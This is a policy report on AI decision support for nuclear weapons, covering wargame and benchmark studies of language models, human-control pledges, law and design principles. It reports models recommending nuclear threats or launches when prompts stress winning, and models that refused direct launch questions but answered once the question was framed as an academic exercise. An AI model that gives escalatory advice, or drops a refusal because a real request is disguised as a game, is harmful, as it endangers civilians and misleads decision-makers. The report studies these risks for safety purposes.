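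League and Dawson contrast their result with an explanation from the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text that has much coercive strategy and few examples of de-escalation. The two explanations are compatible, since an instruction to win could lead a model to draw on that kind of text. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. They acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference mattered.

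### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues asked models separate questions instead of having them play a game. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, and at Scale AI, a company that sells AI services to customers including governments. Their benchmark contains 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Seventy-six concern escalation, and the rest cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

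The researchers varied which country was making the decision and added or removed sentences, which produced 9,514 prompts. Between July and October 2026, they gave each prompt to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In one escalation scenario, conventional attacks have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model recommends one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers shuffled the options each time.

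The table gives the results for escalation. Conventional threats and attacks make up the rest of the answers.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts on which all five runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
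| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, compared with 40 per cent if options were picked at random. Nuclear use was below 2 per cent for every model, so nearly all the nuclear recommendations were threats. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that recommend nuclear threats this readily could make them seem normal.

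The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. Across all eight, the five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two officers who put the same question to the same model could get advice on opposite sides of the nuclear threshold. For DeepSeek, 78 per cent of nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. The most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

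How often the models chose a nuclear option depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they did so in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. GLM's rate was 55 per cent for North Korea and 13 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do plan to threaten nuclear use early. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

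The difference could still mislead a staff that used a model to play an opponent in a planning exercise. The model would make nuclear threats about three times as often when playing North Korea as when playing the United States in the same circumstances. Intelligence analysts would have to judge whether that is realistic, because the benchmark cannot show it.

Extra pressure in the prompt had a smaller effect. The researchers added one sentence about a threat to the state's survival and another that mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. Together, these increased the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change.

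A model's record on escalation is also a poor guide to its advice on other nuclear questions. Gemini recommended against escalation more often than any other model, yet it declined to cooperate in 69 per cent of its answers on arms control. Almost every answer from every model opposed building new nuclear arsenals. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which announced the results on 3 December, warns against reading them as a ranking of models for nuclear decision support.

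### Why one model can look both cautious and reckless

GPT-5.2 took part in Payne's tournament, in the benchmark and in a third experiment, which had the most extreme results. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) presented models with the last round of an imaginary board game. Two nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called oranium, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The model acts as Alpha's adviser. The prompt states that Alpha's leaders expect it to win, and that launching eliminates Beta and wins at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt does not mention civilians or ethics.

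| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Give one recommendation to a real state | Under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended games | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 |
| Payne, games with deadlines | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 |
| Touchent | Advise on one final move, with victory as the goal | 93% to 100% of runs |

Payne's results differ from the benchmark's partly because they are based on whole games instead of individual answers. A small chance of nuclear use at each decision can add up to a serious risk over a long crisis. A model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision, for example, has about a 33 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent decisions (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

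Repetition does not explain GPT-5.2's results, however. At its benchmark rate, the chance of nuclear use over 20 independent decisions would be below 0.2 per cent. To use nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of 20-turn games, it would need a chance of about 5 per cent per turn, more than 500 times its benchmark rate. Turns in a crisis are also not independent, because each side responds to what the other has just done, so one aggressive move can raise the chance of nuclear use on every later turn.

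The goal given to the model explains more of the difference in recommendations than its role does. Payne's scenarios emphasized the consequences of losing, and Touchent instructed the model to win. In the benchmark, the model had to recommend how a country should proceed and decide for itself what mattered. Casting GPT-5.2 as an adviser rather than a leader was not enough to produce restraint, since Touchent also cast it as an adviser.

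Fixed options also affected the results. Payne's menu included eight ways to concede, but the scoring made them unattractive. The benchmark had only one option without a threat or attack, and none for conditional negotiation, a private message to the opponent or a request for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all topics, most of the alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

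GPT-5.2 therefore has no general tendency, as defined here, to use or avoid nuclear weapons. Across these tests, it recommends nuclear use when the prompt makes winning the goal and escalation the surest way to win.

### Can a better prompt prevent escalation?

Elbaum and Panter argue that simple changes can make existing models much less escalatory. They repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' study with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to control. They tried lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its text is, and adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

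| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflect on balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation to the prompt reduced the score by only 8 per cent. Asking the model to write out its thoughts about de-escalation before acting worked far better and eliminated nuclear actions. Without any change, roughly one action in 400 was nuclear. Eight nations each took about 32 actions per game, so this came to about six nuclear actions in ten games.

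Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation in these games is not a fixed property of the model. But they tested one small model in ten games per change, and they did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a prompt that always produced concessions would have scored very well. A staff officer who wanted stronger options could also use the same method just as easily to steer the model toward escalation.

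A lower temperature makes a model's answers more alike, which would reduce the contradictions that Jensen and colleagues found, but it does not make the answers better. If the model's most likely answer to a question is a nuclear threat, a low temperature will produce that threat almost every time, and the officer will not see the disagreement between runs that would have served as a warning.

Touchent found that the language of the prompt can affect whether a model launches. In a version of the board game where Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. The effect depended mostly on the language the model reasoned in. In a separate test with explicit instructions, Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when it read and reasoned in English, but in 37 per cent when it read the same English prompt and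 reasoned in Japanese.

Claude's reasoning in Japanese often referred to the morality of killing millions, although the prompt did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons associates them more with victims. The English results partly fit this explanation. Claude launched in 1 of the 13 English runs whose reasoning contained moral terms, and in 11 of the 17 whose reasoning did not. However, the moral language may not have caused the restraint.

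Using Japanese is not a reliable safeguard, because GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs in every language. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate in the same scenario was 53 per cent in English, 13 per cent in Japanese, and 100 per cent in French and Portuguese. A seemingly harmless instruction to reason in English raised Claude's launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. These results support testing the exact wording that a staff will use more strongly than they support any particular remedy.

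### From simulated crises to real advice

Models have used nuclear weapons in games, and people sometimes conclude that AI tools would push a real leader towards nuclear war. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. The models' choices reflect the models more than the games.
2. The models are more inclined to escalate than the people who would otherwise give the advice.
3. The models in use today behave like the ones researchers tested.
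4. A model inside a working decision-support system behaves like a model on its own.
5. Leaders or their staffs would follow the advice.

GPT-5.2's results varied widely, which is strong evidence against the premise that the choices mainly reflect the model. The models may also respond to the fact that they are playing a game. Touchent used a game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. Such refusals could protect a real leader from reckless advice, but the models stopped refusing when Touchent presented the same decision as an academic exercise. An officer might also get an answer by describing a real plan as an exercise.

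Evidence that models are more escalatory than people is weak. Neither Payne's tournament nor the benchmark included human players. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use "remarkably high" by historical standards, but historical leaders did not make their decisions under the tournament's rules. American officials avoided nuclear weapons in the wargames that Pauly studied, but those games had different scenarios and no score that rewarded escalation. Models' moves also cannot replace the record of human judgement, shaped by players' careers and cultures, that an essay in War on the Rocks argues makes wargames valuable.

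Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts, but in a game without nuclear options. Payne describes the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, while Touchent quotes the study's milder wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The comparison supports concern about some models in some situations, but it does not show how experts would have answered the questions in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. They left experts out because experts often disagree, so a fair comparison would need a large and varied group.

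Developers have since replaced the models Payne tested, and the benchmark's models are also older than the best ones now available. The few results on newer models are informal. Despite its title, Fitoussi's *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026) gave models a wartime decision about a conventional strike. Destroying an enemy missile battery would save 1,000 of their own civilians and kill 1,000 on the other side.

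Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 21 when they came from an invented country, and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5, two other models from the same company. The test is small and uses one scenario, but it gives some reason to think sensitivity to nationality did not disappear with newer models. It also shows that a result for one model may not hold even for closely related models.

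In a real crisis, a commander would get advice from more than a language model alone. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The officer could supply classified reports, question the answer, discard parts of it and send the rest to a commander who had other sources. Jensen and colleagues gave their models only a paragraph of background, with no documents, tools or collaborators. They expect a system with its own instructions and data to behave differently.

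Staff might catch a reckless recommendation, but they might also make the advice more reckless. Asking for ways to "win" a confrontation would recreate the condition in which GPT-5.2 was most dangerous. An officer might also ask for five options and forward only the three strongest, which would remove the restraint the model had shown. How far people would follow the advice depends on their experience, their workload and whether they know its source.

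The same gaps weaken the conclusion that models are safe because they almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. A crisis may involve many linked decisions, a deadline and a leader who insists on not losing, and the benchmark did not test these together. Matlin argues that simulated crises can expose failures in a model but cannot establish that it is safe to use. On that view, Payne's games are useful because they put the models under pressures that an ordinary question leaves out, although those pressures also make the games poor forecasts.

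## What human control requires

Governments usually respond to worries about AI and nuclear weapons by promising human control, meaning that people will decide on nuclear use. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found wide support for this principle but no agreement on which actions people must keep for themselves. The promise has at least four readings, from the least demanding to the most:

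- A person gives the order, and no machine can launch a nuclear weapon without it.
- A person can refuse. Someone has the authority, the time and a real opportunity to reject what a machine proposes.
- A person understands the grounds for the decision and can check them.
- People control every system that shapes those grounds, including intelligence and targeting tools outside nuclear command.

Much of the vocabulary of human control comes from international talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that some states there want "meaningful human control", while others think the human role should depend on the circumstances. In 2025 most of them supported a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". A UN report, summarised by Su and colleagues, lists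 requirements for operators that go well beyond giving the order: enough information about the weapon and the situation, and the ability to exercise judgement, limit the weapon's targets, change its mission and switch it off.

### Three hard cases

The readings give different answers when a machine does part of the work.

| Case | Does a person give the order? | Can a person refuse? | Can a person check the grounds? | Do people control the systems behind them? |
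|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader approves one of three options that a machine drafted | Yes | Yes, if refusing all three is a real choice | Only if staff can explain what the machine left out | Only if people set its goal and reviewed its work |
| An officer has 90 seconds to confirm a machine's assessment | Yes, the leader still decides | Perhaps, depending on what happens if the officer does not answer | Barely | Only through earlier testing |
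| A conventional targeting tool recommends a site that also serves nuclear forces | Yes, but the order is a conventional one | Yes, but the commander may see no reason to | Only if someone knows the site's nuclear role | Not if nuclear rules ignore conventional tools |

A leader who chooses from options generated by software has less freedom than their formal authority suggests, but the same was true of leaders who chose from Cold War plans written by human staffs. The main difference is that an officer who helped write a plan can explain why it contains no smaller strike. If the staff have only the software's output, perhaps nobody in the conference knows which options it discarded or what goal it was optimizing for. The leader could still refuse the options but could not check the reasoning behind them.

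The officer with 90 seconds has half the time that American warning teams now get, but some real deadlines are shorter. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that in May 2025 the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. With so little time, it matters a great deal what the system does when an officer doesn't respond. If it treats silence as agreement, it will count an officer who is still reading when the time runs out as having confirmed the warning.

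An officer's confirmation is useful only if the officer would withhold it when the machine is wrong. Suppose officers confirm 99 per cent of correct warnings and 95 per cent of false ones. By Bayes' rule, a confirmation then raises the odds of a real attack by only about 4 per cent (0.99 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.04). If they confirmed only 20 per cent of false warnings, it would raise the odds almost fivefold. A leader told only that a warning was "confirmed" could not tell which case applied. Automation bias and short deadlines both make officers more likely to confirm false warnings, so a human check can meet a requirement for human approval while adding almost no evidence about whether an attack is real.

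### How conventional tools could cause nuclear escalation

In the targeting case, the damage is done before anyone makes a nuclear decision. A 2025 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, argues that AI can contribute to nuclear escalation without being used in a nuclear system, because conventional and nuclear forces share launchers, command links and sensors. Specialists call this entanglement. For example, American early-warning satellites watch for both conventional and nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead.

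Applied to the targeting case, the argument has four steps:

1. A decision-support system ranks targets by their value in the conventional war. Its data omit a site's nuclear role, or its ranking gives that role little weight.
2. A commander approves the strike for conventional reasons.
3. The opponent sees an attack on part of its nuclear force and cannot tell that the attacker meant something else.
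4. Fearing that it will lose the ability to retaliate, the opponent raises its alert level or uses nuclear weapons first.

This would be inadvertent escalation. SIPRI adds that AI is better at physical problems, such as predicting where a missile will land, than at judging intentions or resolve. The commander needs to judge these to foresee how the opponent will react.

SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure even if AI helps find mobile missiles and submarines, but considers the smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea more vulnerable. A state that keeps missiles ready to launch on warning has less time to discover a misunderstanding than one that stores its warheads separately from its missiles.

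Such sites have been attacked in recent wars, although these attacks don't establish the whole chain. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but its November 2024 doctrine lists drones among the "aerospace attacks" that might lead to nuclear use. Su and colleagues also report that the BrahMos missiles India fired in May 2025 at the airbase near Pakistan's nuclear planners had AI-based guidance, but they do not suggest that software chose the target.

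The argument is plausible, but the evidence that AI makes this danger worse is still thin. SIPRI supports the claim that language models choose more escalatory options than people do by citing an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which models controlled every nation, with no human players. Human planners can also overlook a site's nuclear role. AI would add to the problem mainly by recommending more targets, because a staff that receives hundreds of them has less time to check what else each site does. The same software could reduce the problem if its data identified which sites also have a nuclear role.

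Su and colleagues point out that American policy requires a human "in the loop" for critical nuclear actions, but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional weapons. The tool that recommends a shared site falls under the looser standard, even though its mistakes could have nuclear consequences. A House defence bill would create an Air Force centre to oversee the integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre might help planners notice shared sites, but closer integration could also create more of them.

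Only the broadest reading of human control clearly covers this case, and that reading is unworkable if taken literally, because a leader's view of a crisis also depends on weather forecasts, translation software and news feeds. No government could supervise all of these the way it supervises a launch system. A narrower version would cover tools that recommend or interpret attacks on nuclear-related sites.

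### What states have promised

Four statements contain the main public commitments.

| Statement | Nuclear-armed states | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | To keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Working paper for the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | To keep "human control and involvement" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" a national decision on nuclear use |
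| Blueprint for Action from a summit on military AI in Seoul, September 2024 | France, Pakistan, United Kingdom, United States | To maintain "human control and involvement" in nuclear decision-making |
| Meeting of Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, 16 November 2024 | China, United States | To "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The most important difference is that the American, British and French statements include the word "informing", so they cover the information behind the decision as well as the decision itself. The understanding between China and the United States covers only the decision, so it would allow a leader to follow a machine's advice without understanding that advice. But "involvement" is a weak word, because it includes an officer glancing at a screen.

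Sources differ on how many states have made a pledge. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) names four: the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France. SIPRI counts "just over half" of the nine nuclear-armed states. In the documents it cites, the fifth is Pakistan, which endorsed the blueprint. Five is the better count if endorsing a joint document is enough, and four if a state must have made its own statement or joined one with a few other nuclear powers.

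Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position by October 2025, according to Su and colleagues. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2024 that replacing people in nuclear decisions was "currently impractical", but that was a judgement about present technology, not a commitment about the future. Su and colleagues think all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Russia, broadly accept human control as an unwritten norm.

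Another reason some governments without nuclear weapons distrust these pledges is that their officials worry that promising human control makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Because of such objections, the United States left the principle out of the updated version of a declaration on military AI that it was asking other states to support in 2023.

### American law

Federal law does not clearly ban letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*).

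AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists this section among laws that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions, but the section is a statement of policy and contains no prohibition or penalty. It also deals more with carrying out the president's decision than with the advice that leads to it.

Several proposals would go further. A Senate bill, S. 4113, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon (Congress Docket, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that includes rules on military AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the rules as stressing human judgement while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. By mid-October the full House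 had passed its own version, but the Senate's had not moved beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A ban on launching by AI would guarantee that a person gives the order, but it would not cover AI that drafts the options or assesses the warning.

### UN resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The resolution demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It is not legally binding and does not define control or oversight.

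The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) plus Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. Some accounts give 115 to 8, which was the committee vote on 6 November.

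Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, set out the reasons that six of the nuclear-armed states gave:

- Russia considered the debate premature, because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed the matter among themselves.
- France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar.
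- Pakistan thought the text missed risks outside nuclear command systems and ignored differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose.

They give no reasons for India, Israel or North Korea. The United States gave a different explanation, warning of "centralized control over a critical technology", for its position on a broader resolution on military AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

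France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already promised human control, so their votes against the resolution did not necessarily reject that principle. Their objection to the text has some basis, because the preamble mentions AI's possible benefits for disarmament but none for warning or communications. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that nuclear-armed states also did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about their conduct. Pakistan's complaint about risks outside nuclear command is close to SIPRI's argument about conventional tools.

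### The case for automatic retaliation

One drawback of human control is that an attacker might hope to prevent retaliation by destroying a country's leadership and communications before anyone could order it. A system that retaliates without a human order would remove that hope.

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic nuclear command system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If it found none, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. Some form of the system may still be active.

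Perimeter satisfied the rule that a person gives the order, because the official in the bunker still had to act. That official could presumably have refused, but would have had little way to check what had happened. The system's advantage over launch on warning was that it waited for an explosion, so a false report of incoming missiles could not trigger it. Leaders who trusted it would also have had less reason to launch early. However, its two conditions were not independent, because one accidental nuclear explosion near the capital could have both set off the sensors and cut the link.

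Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs an equivalent, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. Their proposal is a serious answer to the weakness in American command that worried Blair, but Britain's letters of last resort offer a remedy without automation, since they leave any launch to a submarine captain. An automatic system could also malfunction, and hackers could attack it. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, though the market recovered and a nuclear strike could not be reversed.

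### Can automation make a threat more believable?

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) distinguishes Perimeter's defensive purpose from an offensive one, in which a state might automate its nuclear weapons to make others give way. Threats against a nuclear-armed opponent are hard to make believable because carrying them out would invite destruction. That risk would not stop a computer unless someone programmed the computer to account for it. A leader could therefore make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

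Their experiments tested this idea with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and President Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks the invading forces with missiles or aircraft. In one version people decide whether to launch, while in the other AI will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. Both versions state that British and American intelligence has confirmed the order.

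| | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 British adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 British adults, February 2024 | 117 British MPs, October 2024 |
| Design | Each saw one version | Each saw one version, with milder wording | Each saw both versions, in random order |
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% for both |
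| Support for defying the threat | Lower with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | 9 percentage points lower with automation |
| Expected risk of accidental nuclear use | 13 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

The results only partly support the theory that people back down from automated threats because they find them more credible. The public did find them more credible. The MPs did not, but they still became less willing to defy the threats, so something else must have influenced them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, which the experiment did not test: the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify retreating from a machine.

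The scenario also favoured automation, because participants knew that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to decide whether Russia was bluffing. The MPs saw both versions and might have guessed what the researchers were comparing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports such designs. Even in the first survey, 42 to 47 per cent of participants supported defying the threat. Since the scenario concerned an invasion, it provides little evidence about whether Perimeter would deter an attack on a country's leaders.

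Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, but their theory implies that it works as a threat because nobody can be relied on to stop the launch. Keeping a human veto would weaken that threat and so work against the system's purpose. A pledge that a person will give the order matters most against the temptation to automate for this advantage, even though it does little about flawed advice.

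### AI in nuclear operations in 2026

Little public evidence suggests that any state is close to handing nuclear decisions to machines. Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that no autonomous nuclear weapon system was thought to be in operation. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly travel autonomously once deployed. The commander of Russia's missile forces has said that AI is being introduced to automate some routine operations but still needs study. Britain's defence ministry said in 2025 that it was researching the risks of AI in sensitive uses. China is building a layered network of warning sensors, but Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and China's move towards launch on warning.

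Scharre and Depp judge in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Their June assessment relies on public information, so it cannot rule out classified projects. It is compatible with Strategic Command's stated plans for AI, because a command can want a technology that the wider department does not treat as urgent.

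The Pentagon is instead concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. American forces are therefore adopting decision support fastest in conventional operations, where the pledges on nuclear use do not clearly apply.

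## Design principles for decision support

A government can promise human control and still build tools that mislead the people who decide. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". To serve as a safeguard, a design principle has to specify the failure it prevents, its drawbacks and a test that a badly built system would fail. "Keep a human in the loop" is too vague, because a system would meet it even if its officers confirmed every alarm.

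Most of the ten principles in the table respond to failures that have already happened in warning systems, battles or experiments.

| Principle | Failure it prevents | Main cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep warning channels independent, with no shared model or data source | One fault makes several channels report the same false attack | Duplicate software, equipment and staff | Plant a false signal in one channel and check that no other channel repeats it |
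| Show the base rate, the evidence for and against, and the tool's past errors | A leader takes an alarm as proof | A longer briefing | After an exercise, ask listeners how likely an attack was and compare their answers with the evidence |
| Let the tool answer "unknown" | The tool turns ambiguous data into a confident verdict | More cases for people to resolve | Present signals unlike its training data and count the confident answers |
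| Present waiting and de-escalation as full options | A menu of strikes steers the leader towards a strike | Planning time and a longer menu | Check that every menu describes them in as much detail as the strikes |
| Assign a human dissenter with direct access to the leader | Advisers agree because they all rely on one report | A trained officer on every shift and time in the conference | Plant an error and see whether the leader hears an objection |
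| Separate test data from live systems | Staff mistake an exercise for an attack, as in 1979 | A second site and less realistic tests | Try to send harmless test data to a live display |
| Bar some functions from AI | An error becomes an order that nobody chose | Slower action and no automatic retaliation | Trace every connection between the AI and the launch system |
| Keep a working fallback without AI | Staff cannot work when the tool fails | Double training and maintenance | Switch the tool off during an exercise without notice |
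| Test repeatedly with varied wording, states and deadlines | A good result on one prompt hides bad advice on another | Many runs, repeated after every update | Have a separate team repeat the tests |
| Log outputs for later review | Investigators cannot reconstruct an error | More secret records to protect | Pick an exercise at random and reconstruct what each person saw |

### Evidence a leader can weigh

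Warning channels need independent software as well as independent sensors. Two command posts with different sensors would still share a weakness if they interpreted the data with the same AI model, or with two products built on the same underlying model. It would be safer to show each sensor's own reading beside the AI's combined estimate, through a path that bypasses the model. Tests with deliberately planted faults can expose a shared weakness but cannot prove that none exists, and if even a small share of faults affects both channels, agreement between sensors is much less convincing.

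*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes how states avoid a single shared vulnerability in nuclear command and limit how much of the force any one point can reach.

Staff cannot give a leader an exact base rate for nuclear attack, but they can give a range and explain why their estimates differ. They can state a sensor's error record more precisely if they count how many of its alarms were false. "Three alarms in eight years, all false" is more informative to a leader than "right on 99.9 per cent of days", although both could describe the same sensor.

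Letting a tool answer "unknown" can reduce its errors, but it leaves people with more signals to resolve. Suppose a tool classifies 1,000 ambiguous signals and gets 100 wrong. If it could answer "unknown" for 200 signals, including 90 of those it would have got wrong, it would make ten errors in the other 800. Its error rate would fall from 10 per cent to just over 1 per cent, but people would have to resolve the 200 signals themselves. A tool that always answered "unknown" would make no errors, so a test has to limit both errors and "unknown" answers.

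Procedures must also define "unknown". In a crisis, NORAD was prepared to count an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack. Officers who interpreted "unknown" the same way would mistake a useful answer for another sign of attack.

### Options and dissent

Waiting is a full option only if staff plan it as carefully as they would plan a strike. The plan should identify which sensor will report next, which forces would survive if the warning were real, and who could order retaliation later. It should also list what the leader could do in the meantime, such as moving to safety or contacting the opponent.

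Hays recommends screens that show the trade-offs between courses of action instead of a yes-or-no choice, so that civilian leaders have time to explore diplomatic responses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, where one panellist argued that slow responses can themselves calm a crisis.

A dissenter needs evidence as well as permission to speak. On the *Vincennes*, an officer suggested that an approaching aircraft might be commercial, but the captain fired anyway. A dissenter in a launch conference should therefore have separate access to the raw sensor data and a fixed time to speak, perhaps 15 seconds, before anyone recommends a response, but no veto. Leaders might learn to ignore someone whose job was to object, so the dissenter should be free to agree when the evidence is strong. The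 case for this role is inferred from past errors and has not been tested directly in a launch conference.

### Which functions to bar

Specialists agree most about AI's role in launching nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls AI for automated retaliation highly risky and recommends avoiding it. Hays also puts crisis advice in the highest risk group if people treat it as authoritative under time pressure. His middle group includes software that reroutes messages and could accidentally leave out a key decision-maker. His lowest group includes equipment maintenance and training simulators.

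The sources disagree more about planning. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) would ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans and from revising those targets during a nuclear war. He would also keep warning software physically disconnected from launch authority. Hays would let AI help adapt plans, as long as people made the decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also says AI could make planning more efficient.

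Austin Long, a former Joint Staff official who wrote a paper for the federation's meeting, rates planning as one of the less risky uses. Machine learning already helps American analysts sort the satellite images used for targeting. But he rates software that reassigns weapons during an attack among the riskier uses, even if it needs authorisation.

Limiting AI in planning according to the time available to check its work would be better than banning it entirely. Planners could let AI draft options in peacetime, when staff have weeks to examine them, and bar it from changing targets during an attack. A total ban would be simpler to enforce, but it could prevent planners from developing smaller or better-checked options.

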